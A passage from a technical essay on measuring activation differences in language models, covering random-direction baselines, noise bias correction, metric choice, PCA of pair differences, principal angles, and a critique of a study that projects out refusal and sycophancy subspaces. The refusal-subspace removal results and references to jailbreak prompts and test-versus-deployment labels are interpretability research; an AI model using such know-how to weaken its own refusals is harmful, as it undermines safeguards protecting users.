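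Suppose one of 4,096 dimensions has a variance of 1,000, the others each have a variance of 1, and Δ lies entirely along the high-variance dimension. A uniformly random direction still has an average share of 0.02%. If we instead draw a vector from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance Σ and rescale it to length 1, its average share is about 15%.

This second baseline is fairer because it imitates how researchers obtain directions. If two classes don't differ, their estimated mean difference is sampling noise with a covariance proportional to Σ, so a draw from Σ is what the mean-difference method would produce. We can make such a draw without computing Σ if we subtract from each activation the average of its own condition, multiply each result by a separate random number from a standard normal distribution, add them all up and rescale the sum to length 1. If we didn't subtract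 the condition averages, the difference between the conditions would count as variance, and the baseline would partly contain the effect it should be compared with.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They built a mean-difference direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of prompts about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. They then drew 320 random directions of each of three kinds and measured the cosine between each one and the mean difference. Because the cosines were centred close to zero, squaring their standard deviation gives the average share.

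| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all dimensions | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 11% |
| Mean of the pair differences with random signs | 0.577 | 33% |

A random direction inside an eight-dimensional subspace captures, on average, an eighth of the squared length of the part of Δ that lies in that subspace. The average share of 11% in the second row therefore implies that about nine tenths of the squared length of the mean difference lay in just eight dimensions. In such a model, a candidate direction with a share of 10% would be 500 times the uniform baseline but no better than a random direction within the dominant dimensions.

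The third baseline is too strict for testing a share because it retains part of the effect. If all 128 pair differences were identical, averaging them with random signs would always give a vector along Δ or exactly opposite to it, with a share of 100% even if the effect were real. Luo and colleagues also show that using more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce this overlap. They recommend publishing the distribution of cosines between the random directions and the real one to show readers what a baseline has removed.

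Zai and colleagues provide another useful comparison. They tried to rebuild joint directions from single directions for unrelated tendencies, and the average residual in Llama was 0.77, which corresponds to a share of about 38%. Two random directions would have a share of about 0.05%. The 84% for the matching directions is therefore well above chance, but much of it comes from something that all their personality directions have in common.

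Experiments that remove a subspace require the same choice of baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares projecting out a chosen subspace with projecting out a random one of the same dimension. The random subspace contains far less of the activations, as the paper acknowledges, so this control can't separate the effect of removing the chosen subspace in particular from the effect of removing any subspace that the model uses heavily.

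### Noise makes the difference longer

We never observe the true Δ. We estimate it from a limited number of examples, and the estimate is Δ̂ = Δ + ε, where ε is the sampling error. Its squared length is

‖Δ̂‖² = ‖Δ‖² + 2Δ·ε + ‖ε‖²

The errors average to zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. The last term doesn't, because squares can't cancel. An average of n independent activations has covariance Σ/n, and the difference between two such averages has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The expected value of ‖ε‖² is the sum of the error variances over all dimensions, which is the trace of that matrix, so

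E‖Δ̂‖² = ‖Δ‖² + tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose d = 4,096, every dimension has a variance of 1, and the true average difference has a squared length of 100, half of it along a direction u that we fixed in advance. With 50 examples per condition, noise adds 4096 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 163.8 to the squared length, bringing it to 263.8. Noise adds only 0.04 along u, bringing the numerator to 50.04. The naive share is therefore 50.04/263.8, or about 19%, when the true share is 50%.

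| Examples per condition | Expected squared length | Naive share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 919 | 5% |
| 50 | 264 | 19% |
| 200 | 141 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 108 | 46% |
| No limit | 100 | 50% |

Sampling noise spreads over thousands of dimensions and the probe direction is only one of them, so most of the noise counts as "unexplained". Someone who found a share of 19% might look for the features behind the other 81%, even though most of that 81% would be noise.

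Paired prompts, where each question appears in both conditions, reduce the problem because much of the variation between questions cancels within a pair. The noise term becomes tr(Ω)/n, where Ω is the covariance of the pair differences, as in the formula Li and colleagues use for their correctness direction. If the two activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.8 in every dimension, the noise term in the example falls from 163.8 to 32.8 and the naive share rises to 38%.

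The naive share falls even further below the true share when the direction is also noisy, as when we swap the halves of a small dataset. If we estimate the same true difference twice from separate sets of 50 examples per condition, and use one estimate as u and the other as Δ̂, the naive share is only about 14%, even though the true share is 100%.

Neuroscientists have studied this bias because they compare conditions by the distance between patterns of brain activity. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, note that estimated distances are above zero even when the true distance is zero, and that differences in noise make it hard to compare ratios of distances across brain regions or people. Comparisons between layers or models have the same problem, since a share may rise from one layer to the next only because the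 later layer's activations are less noisy relative to the difference.

### Correcting the bias

The remedy is to avoid squaring the same noise. We split the examples into halves A and B, estimate the difference in each, and multiply one estimate by the other:

corrected share = (u·Δ̂_A)(u·Δ̂_B) / (Δ̂_A·Δ̂_B)

Each estimate is the true difference plus an error, so the product Δ̂_A·Δ̂_B equals ‖Δ‖² plus two terms that each contain one error and a third that multiplies the two errors. The errors are independent and average to zero, so all three terms average to zero and the expected value of the product is exactly ‖Δ‖². By the same argument, the expected value of the numerator is (u·Δ)².

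Diedrichsen and colleagues also derive the variance of such products. In our example, each half has 25 examples per condition and an error variance of 0.08 per dimension. The formula gives a denominator of 100 with a standard deviation of 6.5, and the corrected share is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. So the 100 examples that gave the misleading 19% are enough for a fairly precise estimate.

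Removing the bias makes individual estimates more variable. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) finds that, when the true distance is zero, the unbiased estimate from M parts has M/(M − 1) times the variance of the biased one. The variance doubles with two parts but increases by only 11% with ten. To use more than two parts, we multiply the estimate from each part by the average estimate from all the others, then average the products.

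The corrected share is still not exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of two unbiased estimates. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) warns that splitting the data removes the noise bias from squared distances but not from correlation distances, which also involve division. In the example, the remaining bias is about a tenth of a percentage point because the denominator is far from zero. If the two conditions hardly differ, Δ̂_A·Δ̂_B can be close to zero or negative, and the share can take any value. Checking that the squared length is clearly above zero before dividing by it helps avoid this.

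The errors in the two halves must also be independent, so paraphrases of one question, or prompts from one template, belong in the same half. If u comes from a small dataset, we also need to correct for its noise. This takes two independent estimates of the feature's direction, so that we can calculate its squared length from their product too. Otherwise, we measure the share explained by the noisy estimate, which is lower than the share explained by the underlying feature.

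We can bootstrap a confidence interval by resampling the questions with replacement many times, recomputing the share each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues bootstrapped their correctness scores this way with 1,000 resamples, keeping all responses to a question together. For a corrected share, we have to split the data first and then resample within each half. Otherwise copies of the same question can land in both halves and bring the bias back. Bootstrapping the naive share doesn't remove its bias. Resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data, so in the example the bootstrap values would centre on about 12%, even further from the true 50%.

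### The share depends on the metric

All the formulas above measure length in the ordinary way, which gives every dimension the same weight. Other choices are defensible, and they can change the share a great deal. If a matrix G defines squared length as ΔᵀGΔ, the share along u becomes

(uᵀGΔ)² / ((uᵀGu)(ΔᵀGΔ))

| Metric | G | What the squared length of Δ measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Identity matrix | Distance in the model's own coordinates |
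| Standardised | Inverse variances on the diagonal | Distance in standard deviations of each number |
| Whitened | Σ⁻¹ | How well a linear detector can separate the conditions |
| Causal inner product | Covariance of the vocabulary vectors | How much Δ would change tokens' scores relative to one another |

Suppose Δ = (3, 1), Σ = diag(9, 1) and u = (1, 0), as in the example of the best detector. The ordinary share is 90%. Dividing each component of Δ by the standard deviation of its dimension gives (1, 1), so the share along the first dimension drops to 50%. Whitening gives the same result here because the two dimensions are uncorrelated.

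Correlations can change the share more. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, standardising does nothing. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so the ordinary share of one along the other is 0%, but the whitened share is 64%.

Park et al. proposed the causal inner product, which uses the vectors that turn the final activation into a score for each token. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the formula for applying it to activation differences. If the inner product uses the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary, the squared length of Δ is the variance, across tokens, of the change in score that Δ would cause if the vectors were applied to it directly. A component of Δ that shifts all scores equally adds nothing to this length. This measure is natural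 at the last layer, but at earlier layers the model still processes the activation before computing the scores.

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, dealt with this by using different metrics at different layers. A task vector is the average change in activation when a prompt includes instructions or worked examples. They split each task vector into a part that favours all the permitted answers, a part that favours the correct one, and a residual. At intermediate layers, their metric weighted each direction mainly by its estimated effect on the probabilities of the permitted answers, but at the final layer they used ordinary length. Shares from intermediate layers would therefore not be comparable with shares from the final layer.

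The network itself doesn't determine which metric is right. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that transforming a network's internal coordinates and compensating elsewhere can change the cosines without changing the outputs. In one of its experiments, the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening this representation would multiply the weight of the least variable direction by about 2,400 relative to the most variable one.

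Whitening stops a few dominant directions from deciding the result. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) illustrates this with made-up representations, scoring how well a sum of concept vectors fits each one. In two of them a dominant direction produced a high score, which whitening cut to 0.509 and 0.564. An exactly additive representation scored 1 with or without whitening. But whitening also amplifies directions in which the activations barely vary, which are the hardest to estimate. When Σ has no inverse, the share also depends on how Σ is made invertible. Diedrichsen and colleagues blend the estimated covariance with its own diagonal instead of adding a constant to the diagonal, and say that a weight of about 0.4 on the diagonal usually works well for brain scans.

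The ordinary metric is the natural choice for steering or projecting out a direction, because those operations add or remove ordinary components. The whitened metric makes more sense for questions about detection. A share is hard to interpret unless its author states which metric it uses.

### A worked decomposition

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, combined most of these precautions in a study of words with two grammatical uses, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They took 78 such words and six language models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For every word i in each class c, they averaged the activations over all the sentences in which it occurred, and split this average into four parts:

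M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word adds in both uses, β(c) is what nouns or verbs have in common, and γ(i, c) is the remainder, the part specific to "walk" as a verb. They left out μ and calculated each remaining part's share of their total squared length. Each word appears once in each class and every part averages to zero over the grid, so the cross terms cancel and the three shares add up to 100% whatever the order.

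Noise would have inflated the remainder most, because the remainder includes whatever the other parts leave out. They therefore estimated each squared length as a product of estimates from independent halves of the data, and tested the method on artificial data. They measured between 20% and 22% when the remainder's true share was 20%, even with 50 times as much variation between sentences as between words and classes, and no more than 0.01% when the true share was zero. They also divided every dimension by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions in these models have extreme means and variances.

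At the deepest layer, the word itself accounted for 66–85% of the squared length, the grammatical class for 4–8%, and the remainder for 10–25%, depending on the model. These percentages exclude variation between sentences. When Houghton and colleagues included that variation and a second grammatical distinction, between subjects and objects, the class effect fell to 1–3% of the total.

As a control, they projected the parts onto 200 random subspaces of the same dimension as the real ones. Between 11% and 24% of the remainder lay in the subspace spanned by the word and class effects, while the upper end of the random range was between 2% and 6%, depending on the model. The class direction contained only 0.4–0.7% of the word effect. Across both distinctions this was 4 to 13 times the chance level, so an overlap can be far above chance and still be tiny. The random subspaces were drawn uniformly,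 and dividing by standard deviations doesn't remove correlations between dimensions. Part of the excess may therefore come from directions in which all the activations vary strongly. Drawing the subspaces from the covariance would have been a stricter test.

The noun–verb difference for a single word is twice its class effect plus twice its remainder, and averaging over words leaves only the class effect. Given the ranges above, the average difference accounts for between 14% and 45% of the squared noun–verb differences of individual words.

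## Checking whether one direction is enough: variation between examples and principal angles

A direction can contain all of the average activation difference and still miss most of what changes in each pair of prompts. In the noun–verb comparison, the average difference made up at most 45% of the squared differences of individual words. To find out whether one direction is enough, we have to measure how widely the pair differences Δᵢ scatter around the average Δ, and in how many directions.

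### The average and the scatter around it

We can write each pair difference as the average plus a remainder, Δᵢ = Δ + rᵢ. Its squared length is

‖Δᵢ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + 2Δ·rᵢ + ‖rᵢ‖²

The remainders average to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over all pairs. This leaves

average of ‖Δᵢ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + tr(Ω)

where Ω is again the covariance of the pair differences and tr(Ω) is their total variance. The part along a direction u splits in the same way, so the share of the pair differences along u is

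((u·Δ)² + uᵀΩu) / (‖Δ‖² + tr(Ω))

Suppose two questions have the pair differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), with a squared length of 1, and their total variance is 9. The sum, 10, is the squared length of each pair difference. The direction u = (1, 0) accounts for 100% of the squared length of the average difference but only 10% of that of each pair difference. The other 90% lies along a single direction here, but in a real model it may be spread over thousands. If this variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, only about 0.002 of it would fall on u, and u's share of the total would still be about 10%.

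A direction with a low share can still be important for behaviour. In model A from the first section, u accounts for only 7% of the pair differences but all of the change in the margin. However, a low share does mean that the average poorly describes what happens to any one prompt.

Sampling noise lengthens the average, so small samples make it look more representative than it is. With ten pairs, a true squared length of 1 and variance of 9 appear as 1.9 and 8.1. To correct this, we estimate the variance with n − 1 in the denominator and subtract 1/n of it from the squared length of the average.

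The formula also gives long pair differences more weight than short ones. In model B, the pair differences (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have shares of 94% and 80% along u. Their average is 87%, but the formula gives 91%. If a few prompts have much longer differences than the rest, both figures are worth reporting.

### Directional agreement and steering

A related measure is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair difference and the mean difference. If all the pair differences have the same length, it equals the square root of the fraction of their squared length that comes from the mean. In the 1 + 9 example, this is √0.1, or about 0.32.

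Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether agreement predicts how well steering works. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions. Each set covered one behaviour, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. Braun made two versions of each question, one followed by the answer that showed the behaviour and one by the answer that didn't, and took the difference between their activations at layer 13. The steering vector was the average difference over 250 such pairs. Braun then steered the model on 500 other questions and measured the change in the margin between the two answers.

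Steering moved the margin the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and the proportion ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the experiments, also reports this range. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which the margin moved the wrong way.

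The typical pair difference was about twice as long as the average difference in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The average difference therefore contributed at most about a quarter of the squared length in the most steerable datasets and a sixteenth in the least steerable. A steering direction can still work fairly reliably when most of each pair difference is scatter around the average. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to make the vector, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

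These fractions also determine how many pairs we need. The cosine between an average of n pairs and the true average is roughly

1 / √(1 + tr(Ω) / (n‖Δ‖²))

If the average contributes a sixteenth of the squared length, tr(Ω)/‖Δ‖² is 15, and 150 pairs give a cosine of about 0.95. Similarly, Braun found experimentally that averages of 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair average in most datasets. If the average contributes a quarter, 30 pairs give the same cosine.

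Agreement is also biased upward, because each pair difference is part of the mean we compare it with. Even n unrelated pair differences have an average cosine of about 1/√n with their mean, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.32 for ten. Comparing each pair difference with the mean of all the others removes this bias.

Some of Braun's prompts contained an instruction that encouraged the behaviour in one member of the pair and discouraged it in the other. When these prompts ended before the answer, their pair differences agreed so closely that averages of only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full average in most datasets. Yet no prompt type consistently steered better than the others, so closer agreement is not a reliable sign of better steering when comparing prompt types. The shared instruction probably adds much the same vector to every pair difference, which raises agreement whether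 or not that vector affects the answers. Directions made from the same questions with different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so the activation share of one along another ranged from 0.5% to 74%.

Braun also found that the Fisher discriminant separated the two classes without overlap, even in a dataset where steering worked badly. But Braun fitted the discriminant to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and tested it on the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so this result is not good evidence that the behaviour had a clear direction that the mean difference missed.

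*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets, computing agreement on one half of each dataset and steering on the other. The correlation between agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across models. Dividing the squared length of the average difference by the variance within the two classes gave a measure that did about as well or slightly better, at 0.69 to 0.82. An estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy correlated with steerability at only 0.16 to 0.39.

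They also made artificial activations with a known true direction. In these, the ratio of squared mean to variance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the mean difference was to that direction. This would explain why the ratio predicts steering, although the evidence from the language models is only correlational.

### Principal components of the pair differences

Agreement measures how much the pair differences scatter, but not whether the scatter is spread evenly over many directions or lies mostly along a few. Principal component analysis (PCA) can distinguish these cases. We first subtract the average Δ from every pair difference. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the results vary most, the second is the one with the most variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. To compute them, we put the centred pair differences in a matrix with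 one row per pair and take its singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation that gives all the components and their sizes.

Subtracting the average, or centring, removes the very difference that an activation share usually describes. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give the relation between the two versions of the analysis, which for pair differences is

Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ = Σ (Δᵢ − Δ)(Δᵢ − Δ)ᵀ + nΔΔᵀ

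We analyse the left side when we don't centre. It equals the centred scatter plus a term for the average. Summing the diagonal entries and dividing by n gives the decomposition at the start of this section.

For the pair differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the first centred component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the average difference. A researcher who used it as the direction of change would report an activation share of 0%. Without centring, (0, 1) still comes first, because the pair differences have an average square of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The average direction would come first only if the average difference had a squared length above 9. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the first uncentred component tends to line up with the mean, but Kim and You say the belief that the two are practically the same is folklore that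 holds only under restricted conditions.

Published methods differ on this point. *Representation Engineering* (2023) rescales the pair differences and uses their first principal component as a direction for reading a concept. The *EasySteer* (2025) software package offers two versions, one of which applies PCA to the pair differences. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and applies PCA to all the resulting vectors, which keeps the average difference because the two members end up on opposite sides of zero. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses half of the pair differences before applying PCA, so their average is close to zero and centring removes almost nothing. A principal component has no natural sign, so with all these methods its direction has to be checked afterwards.

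For steering, the average has a clear advantage. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the average is the single vector closest to the pair differences in mean squared distance. This follows from the same decomposition, because the mean of ‖Δᵢ − v‖² is ‖Δ − v‖² + tr(Ω), which is smallest when v = Δ. They also point out that if all pair differences are identical, steering by that vector is perfect, but the centred component doesn't exist because the differences don't vary. On seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering accuracy was 62% to 90% with the average and 32% to 68% with the first component.

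But the component may still contain part of what makes the average work. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took the first component of pair differences from one set of token positions and projected it out of mean-based steering vectors made from other positions. For the stronger of two such vectors, steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

To test whether one direction is enough, it is therefore best to keep the average and the scatter apart. We use the direction of the average as the first basis vector, project it out of the pair differences, and run a centred PCA on what remains. If P contains the average direction and the first few components, the share of the pair differences inside the subspace is

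(‖PᵀΔ‖² + tr(PᵀΩP)) / (‖Δ‖² + tr(Ω))

If a few components raise this share from 10% to 80%, the conditions differ in several consistent ways. If each component adds almost nothing, the variation between examples has no simple structure.

### Choosing the number of components

The share inside the subspace always rises as we add components. With n pairs, n − 1 components account for all the variation among the pairs used to fit them, whatever the data. Suppose we analyse 50 pair differences of pure noise, with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions. The first component accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in those pairs, but only about 0.02% in new ones. We must therefore fit the components on some pairs and measure the share on others, as with a mean-difference direction.

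Parallel analysis is a common way to choose the number. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes the steps:

1. Shuffle the values in each column of the data matrix separately. This keeps the variance of every dimension but destroys the correlations between dimensions.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat with many shuffles.
3. Keep the first component if its singular value is above a chosen percentile of the largest singular values from the shuffled matrices.
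4. If it passes, compare the second singular value with the second ones from the shuffled matrices, and stop at the first component that fails.

*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) replaces the shuffling with random sign flips. It also explains that keeping too few components loses information, while keeping too many includes noise. Real but weak components can have singular values no larger than those from noise, so even a good test will miss some.

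These tests find structure in the scatter, but that structure doesn't always affect behaviour. If half the questions are about medicine and half about law, the change of condition may well shift the two groups differently, producing a strong component that has no effect on the answers. Testing behaviour at several ranks addresses this more directly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combined the first k components into one steering vector, gave it the same length as the mean difference, and repeated its evaluation for different values of k.

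### Principal angles

Two subspaces, such as ones fitted to different questions, can be the same even when their components differ, so comparing the components one by one can be misleading. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, yet the cosine between any vector in the first pair and any vector in the second has an absolute value of only about 0.71. Components with similar variances can easily rotate like this from one sample to the next.

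Principal angles don't depend on the choice of basis. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in subspace A and any vector in subspace B. The next is the smallest angle we can find using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen in each subspace, and so on. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits Björck and Golub (1973) with this definition. The calculation is short:

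1. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and make them the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B.
2. Multiply them to get M = Q_AᵀQ_B.
3. Compute the singular values of M, which are the cosines of the principal angles.
4. Average the squares of the singular values to get the subspace overlap.

Step 3 works because any unit vector in A can be written as Q_A·a and any unit vector in B as Q_B·b, where a and b are also unit vectors. The cosine between Q_A·a and Q_B·b is aᵀMb, and its largest possible value is the first singular value of M.

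*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through an example in three dimensions. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be unit vectors along the axes. Subspace A contains e₁ and e₂. Subspace B contains e₁ and a vector 60° from e₂ towards e₃, which is (0, 1/2, √3/2). Multiplying the bases gives

M = [1, 0; 0, 1/2]

The singular values are 1 and 1/2, so the angles are 0° and 60°, and the overlap is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 62.5%.

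It would be a mistake to conclude that A contains 62.5% of any activation difference in B. The share depends on where in B the difference lies:

| Activation difference | Share inside A |
|---|---|
| Along e₁ | 100% |
| Equal parts of e₁ and B's second axis | 62.5% |
| Along B's second axis | 25% |

When the subspaces have the same dimension, the overlap is the average share inside A over all directions in B, weighting every direction equally. Real activation differences are rarely spread so evenly. If 90% of the squared length of the differences in B lay along the second axis and 10% along e₁, the share inside A would be 32.5%. Measuring how much of a particular difference lies inside a subspace therefore requires its activation share, because the overlap only compares the two subspaces.

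Some papers average the cosines without squaring them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this for subspaces that represent variables such as the answer to a question about cyclic concepts. In the three-dimensional example, this measure would be 75% instead of 62.5%. The baseline is also higher, since two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared cosine of about 0.4%, but their average cosine can be as high as 6%. The paper accounts for this by comparing its values with those of 1,000 random pairs measured in the same way.

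### Unequal sizes, baselines and stability

If A has more dimensions than B, M has only as many singular values as B has dimensions, and the usual overlap averages over these. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that an overlap of 1 then means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. The two may still be very different. For example, a single direction inside a ten-dimensional subspace has an overlap of 1 with it but covers only one of its ten dimensions. We can avoid this ambiguity by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the dimension of A and, separately, by the dimension of B. In this example, the results are 10% and 100%.

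Two uniformly random subspaces of dimension k have an expected overlap of k/d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* confirmed this by simulation before comparing persona subspaces across domains. If the dimensions differ, k is the larger one. As with activation shares, this baseline is very low because it does not account for the dominant directions in the activations. In the earlier example with one dimension of variance 1,000, two directions drawn independently from the covariance have an average squared cosine of about 2%, nearly 100 times the uniform baseline. Two subspaces can therefore have an overlap far above k/d even if they share only the directions in which all activations vary.

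We also need to know how high the overlap could have been, because sampling noise makes estimates of the same subspace from different examples differ. We can measure this effect by fitting the subspace twice, on separate halves of one dataset or on bootstrap resamples of it, and computing the overlap between the results. An overlap of 0.55 between two categories is evidence of a real difference if one of them overlaps with itself at 0.95, but little evidence if it overlaps with itself at only 0.6.

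### Overlap and side effects in six models

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used subspace overlap to study why an intervention on one behaviour often changes others. They tested six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For refusal, they had GPT-4 and Gemini generate 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They also used eight categories from existing sets of jailbreak prompts. For sycophancy, they used statements about geography, history, maths and science, plus matters of opinion.

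In each refusal pair, one prompt told the model to comply with the request and the other told it to follow safety policies strictly. Sharma and colleagues took the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations, centred these differences and ran a PCA. Centring removes the average shift between complying and refusing, so the resulting subspaces describe only how the effect of the instruction varies between requests.

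They suspected that all the categories would look alike because each subspace would contain the model's general decision to refuse or comply. To remove this, they pooled the pair differences from all categories and found the two principal components most correlated with the refusal margin. They projected these out, ran a second PCA in each category and kept two components. The overlap between refusal categories in the three smaller models, averaged over the last 12 layers, was as follows.

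| Model | Overlap before removal | Overlap after removal | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.0006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.0005 |

Sharma and colleagues write that the overlap is high before the removal because the categories share this decision. The numbers support this only for Llama. In the other two models, the overlap was much lower before the removal and rose slightly after it.

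The overlaps are hundreds of times the random baseline, but the subspaces aren't very stable. At the eighth layer from the output, the overlap between a category's subspace and itself after resampling was 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. The average overlap between different categories was 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31, or 76% to 92% of a category's overlap with itself. Much of the apparent difference between categories, particularly in Mistral, may therefore be sampling noise.

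To measure side effects, they projected out one category's subspace and recorded the change in the refusal margin for every category. The effects were large, and removing another category's subspace changed a category's margin almost as much as removing its own. In Gemma, the average change was 5.03 for a category's own subspace and 4.73 for another category's. The figures were 4.06 and 3.71 in Llama, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces changed the margins by only 0.01 to 0.03, but these subspaces also contain far less of the activations.

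Increasing the rank made the interventions less selective. In Gemma at the eighth layer from the output, one component per category gave an average effect of 2.1 on the category itself and 1.2 on the others. Two components gave 4.3 and 3.8. Adding a third left the effect on the category itself about the same, at 4.2, but raised the effect on the others to 5.1.

Overlap predicted the size of the side effects only weakly. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral, so overlap accounted for between 3% and 18% of the variance in effect size. These correlations may be less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest, because the 240 data points behind each one come from just ten pairs of categories, counted in both directions at 12 layers. In Llama, the correlation also depended on the number of decision components removed, falling from 0.54 with one to 0.02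 with four. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap identifies pairs of behaviours that can affect each other, but doesn't reliably predict how strongly. Their results for the deceptive category in Gemma, at the eighth layer from the output, show how weak the relation can be:

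| Other category | Overlap with deceptive | Effect on it of removing the deceptive subspace | Effect on deceptive of removing its subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.09 | −6.99 | −0.31 |
| Copyright | 0.37 | −7.25 | +3.12 |
| Against policy | 0.53 | −7.86 | −7.82 |
| Sexual content | 0.69 | −7.55 | +1.03 |

Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why removing the deceptive subspace lowers the margin for sexual content by 7.55, while removing the sexual-content subspace raises the margin for deceptive content by 1.03. Nor does it explain the third column, where the overlap increases almost eightfold and the effect barely changes. The effects depend mostly on the subspace removed and very little on the category measured.

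The results on jailbreak prompts cast doubt even on the weaker claim that overlap shows which behaviours can interact. In Gemma, the subspace for sexual content had an overlap of at most 0.10 with those of the other seven categories, but removing it lowered each of their margins by 3.7 to 4.0. In the sycophancy experiment, the maths and science subspaces had an overlap of 0.84 in the same model. Removing the maths subspace lowered the margin for science by 3.15, while removing the science subspace raised the margin for maths by 0.25.

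Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the asymmetry to how closely each subspace aligns with the decision components, measured by principal angles. If so, smaller angles should go with larger effects, but in Mistral-7B they did not. Removing the deceptive subspace, which was the closest to the decision components at 35°, changed the other margins by no more than 0.6, while removing the against-policy subspace, at 65°, changed them by about 15. In several of the larger models, bigger angles went with bigger effects.

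The design may explain part of the mismatch. The overlaps were computed after the decision components were removed from the subspaces, but the interventions projected out the original subspaces. Projecting out a subspace also removes any part of the activation there that is the same for every prompt. Removing this constant part could shift all the margins by a similar amount, which would fit the nearly uniform effects in the table. A fairer test would compute the overlap for the same subspaces it removes, and would replace only the part of the activation that differs between conditions.

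## What canonical correlation and representational similarity can add

Projections and principal angles compare vectors that share the same coordinates. Two different models don't share coordinates. The first number in one model's activations has no connection with the first number in the other's, and the activations may differ in length. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoid this problem by comparing patterns across the same prompts, run through both models. A label that marks each prompt as test or deployment can also take the place of one model, and the score then measures how closely the other model's activations follow the label. This score can be 1 when the label accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in the activations, so it doesn't measure the share of variation that the label explains.

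### An example with four conditions

Suppose each of a model's activations has two coordinates. The first is 1 for test prompts and −1 for deployment prompts. The second is 2 for benchmark format and −2 for casual format. Crossing context with format, as Devbunova did, gives four conditions at (±1, ±2) and six pairs of conditions.

| Pairs that differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance | Part from context |
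|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Format only | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 4 |

The squared distances add up to 80, and context accounts for 16 of that, or 20% of all the variation among the four conditions. The average difference between test and deployment is (2, 0), so its activation share along the first axis is 100%.

Linear regression also gives 20%. If we predict the activations from the test label, the fraction of their variance that the label accounts for is

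R² = ‖qᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

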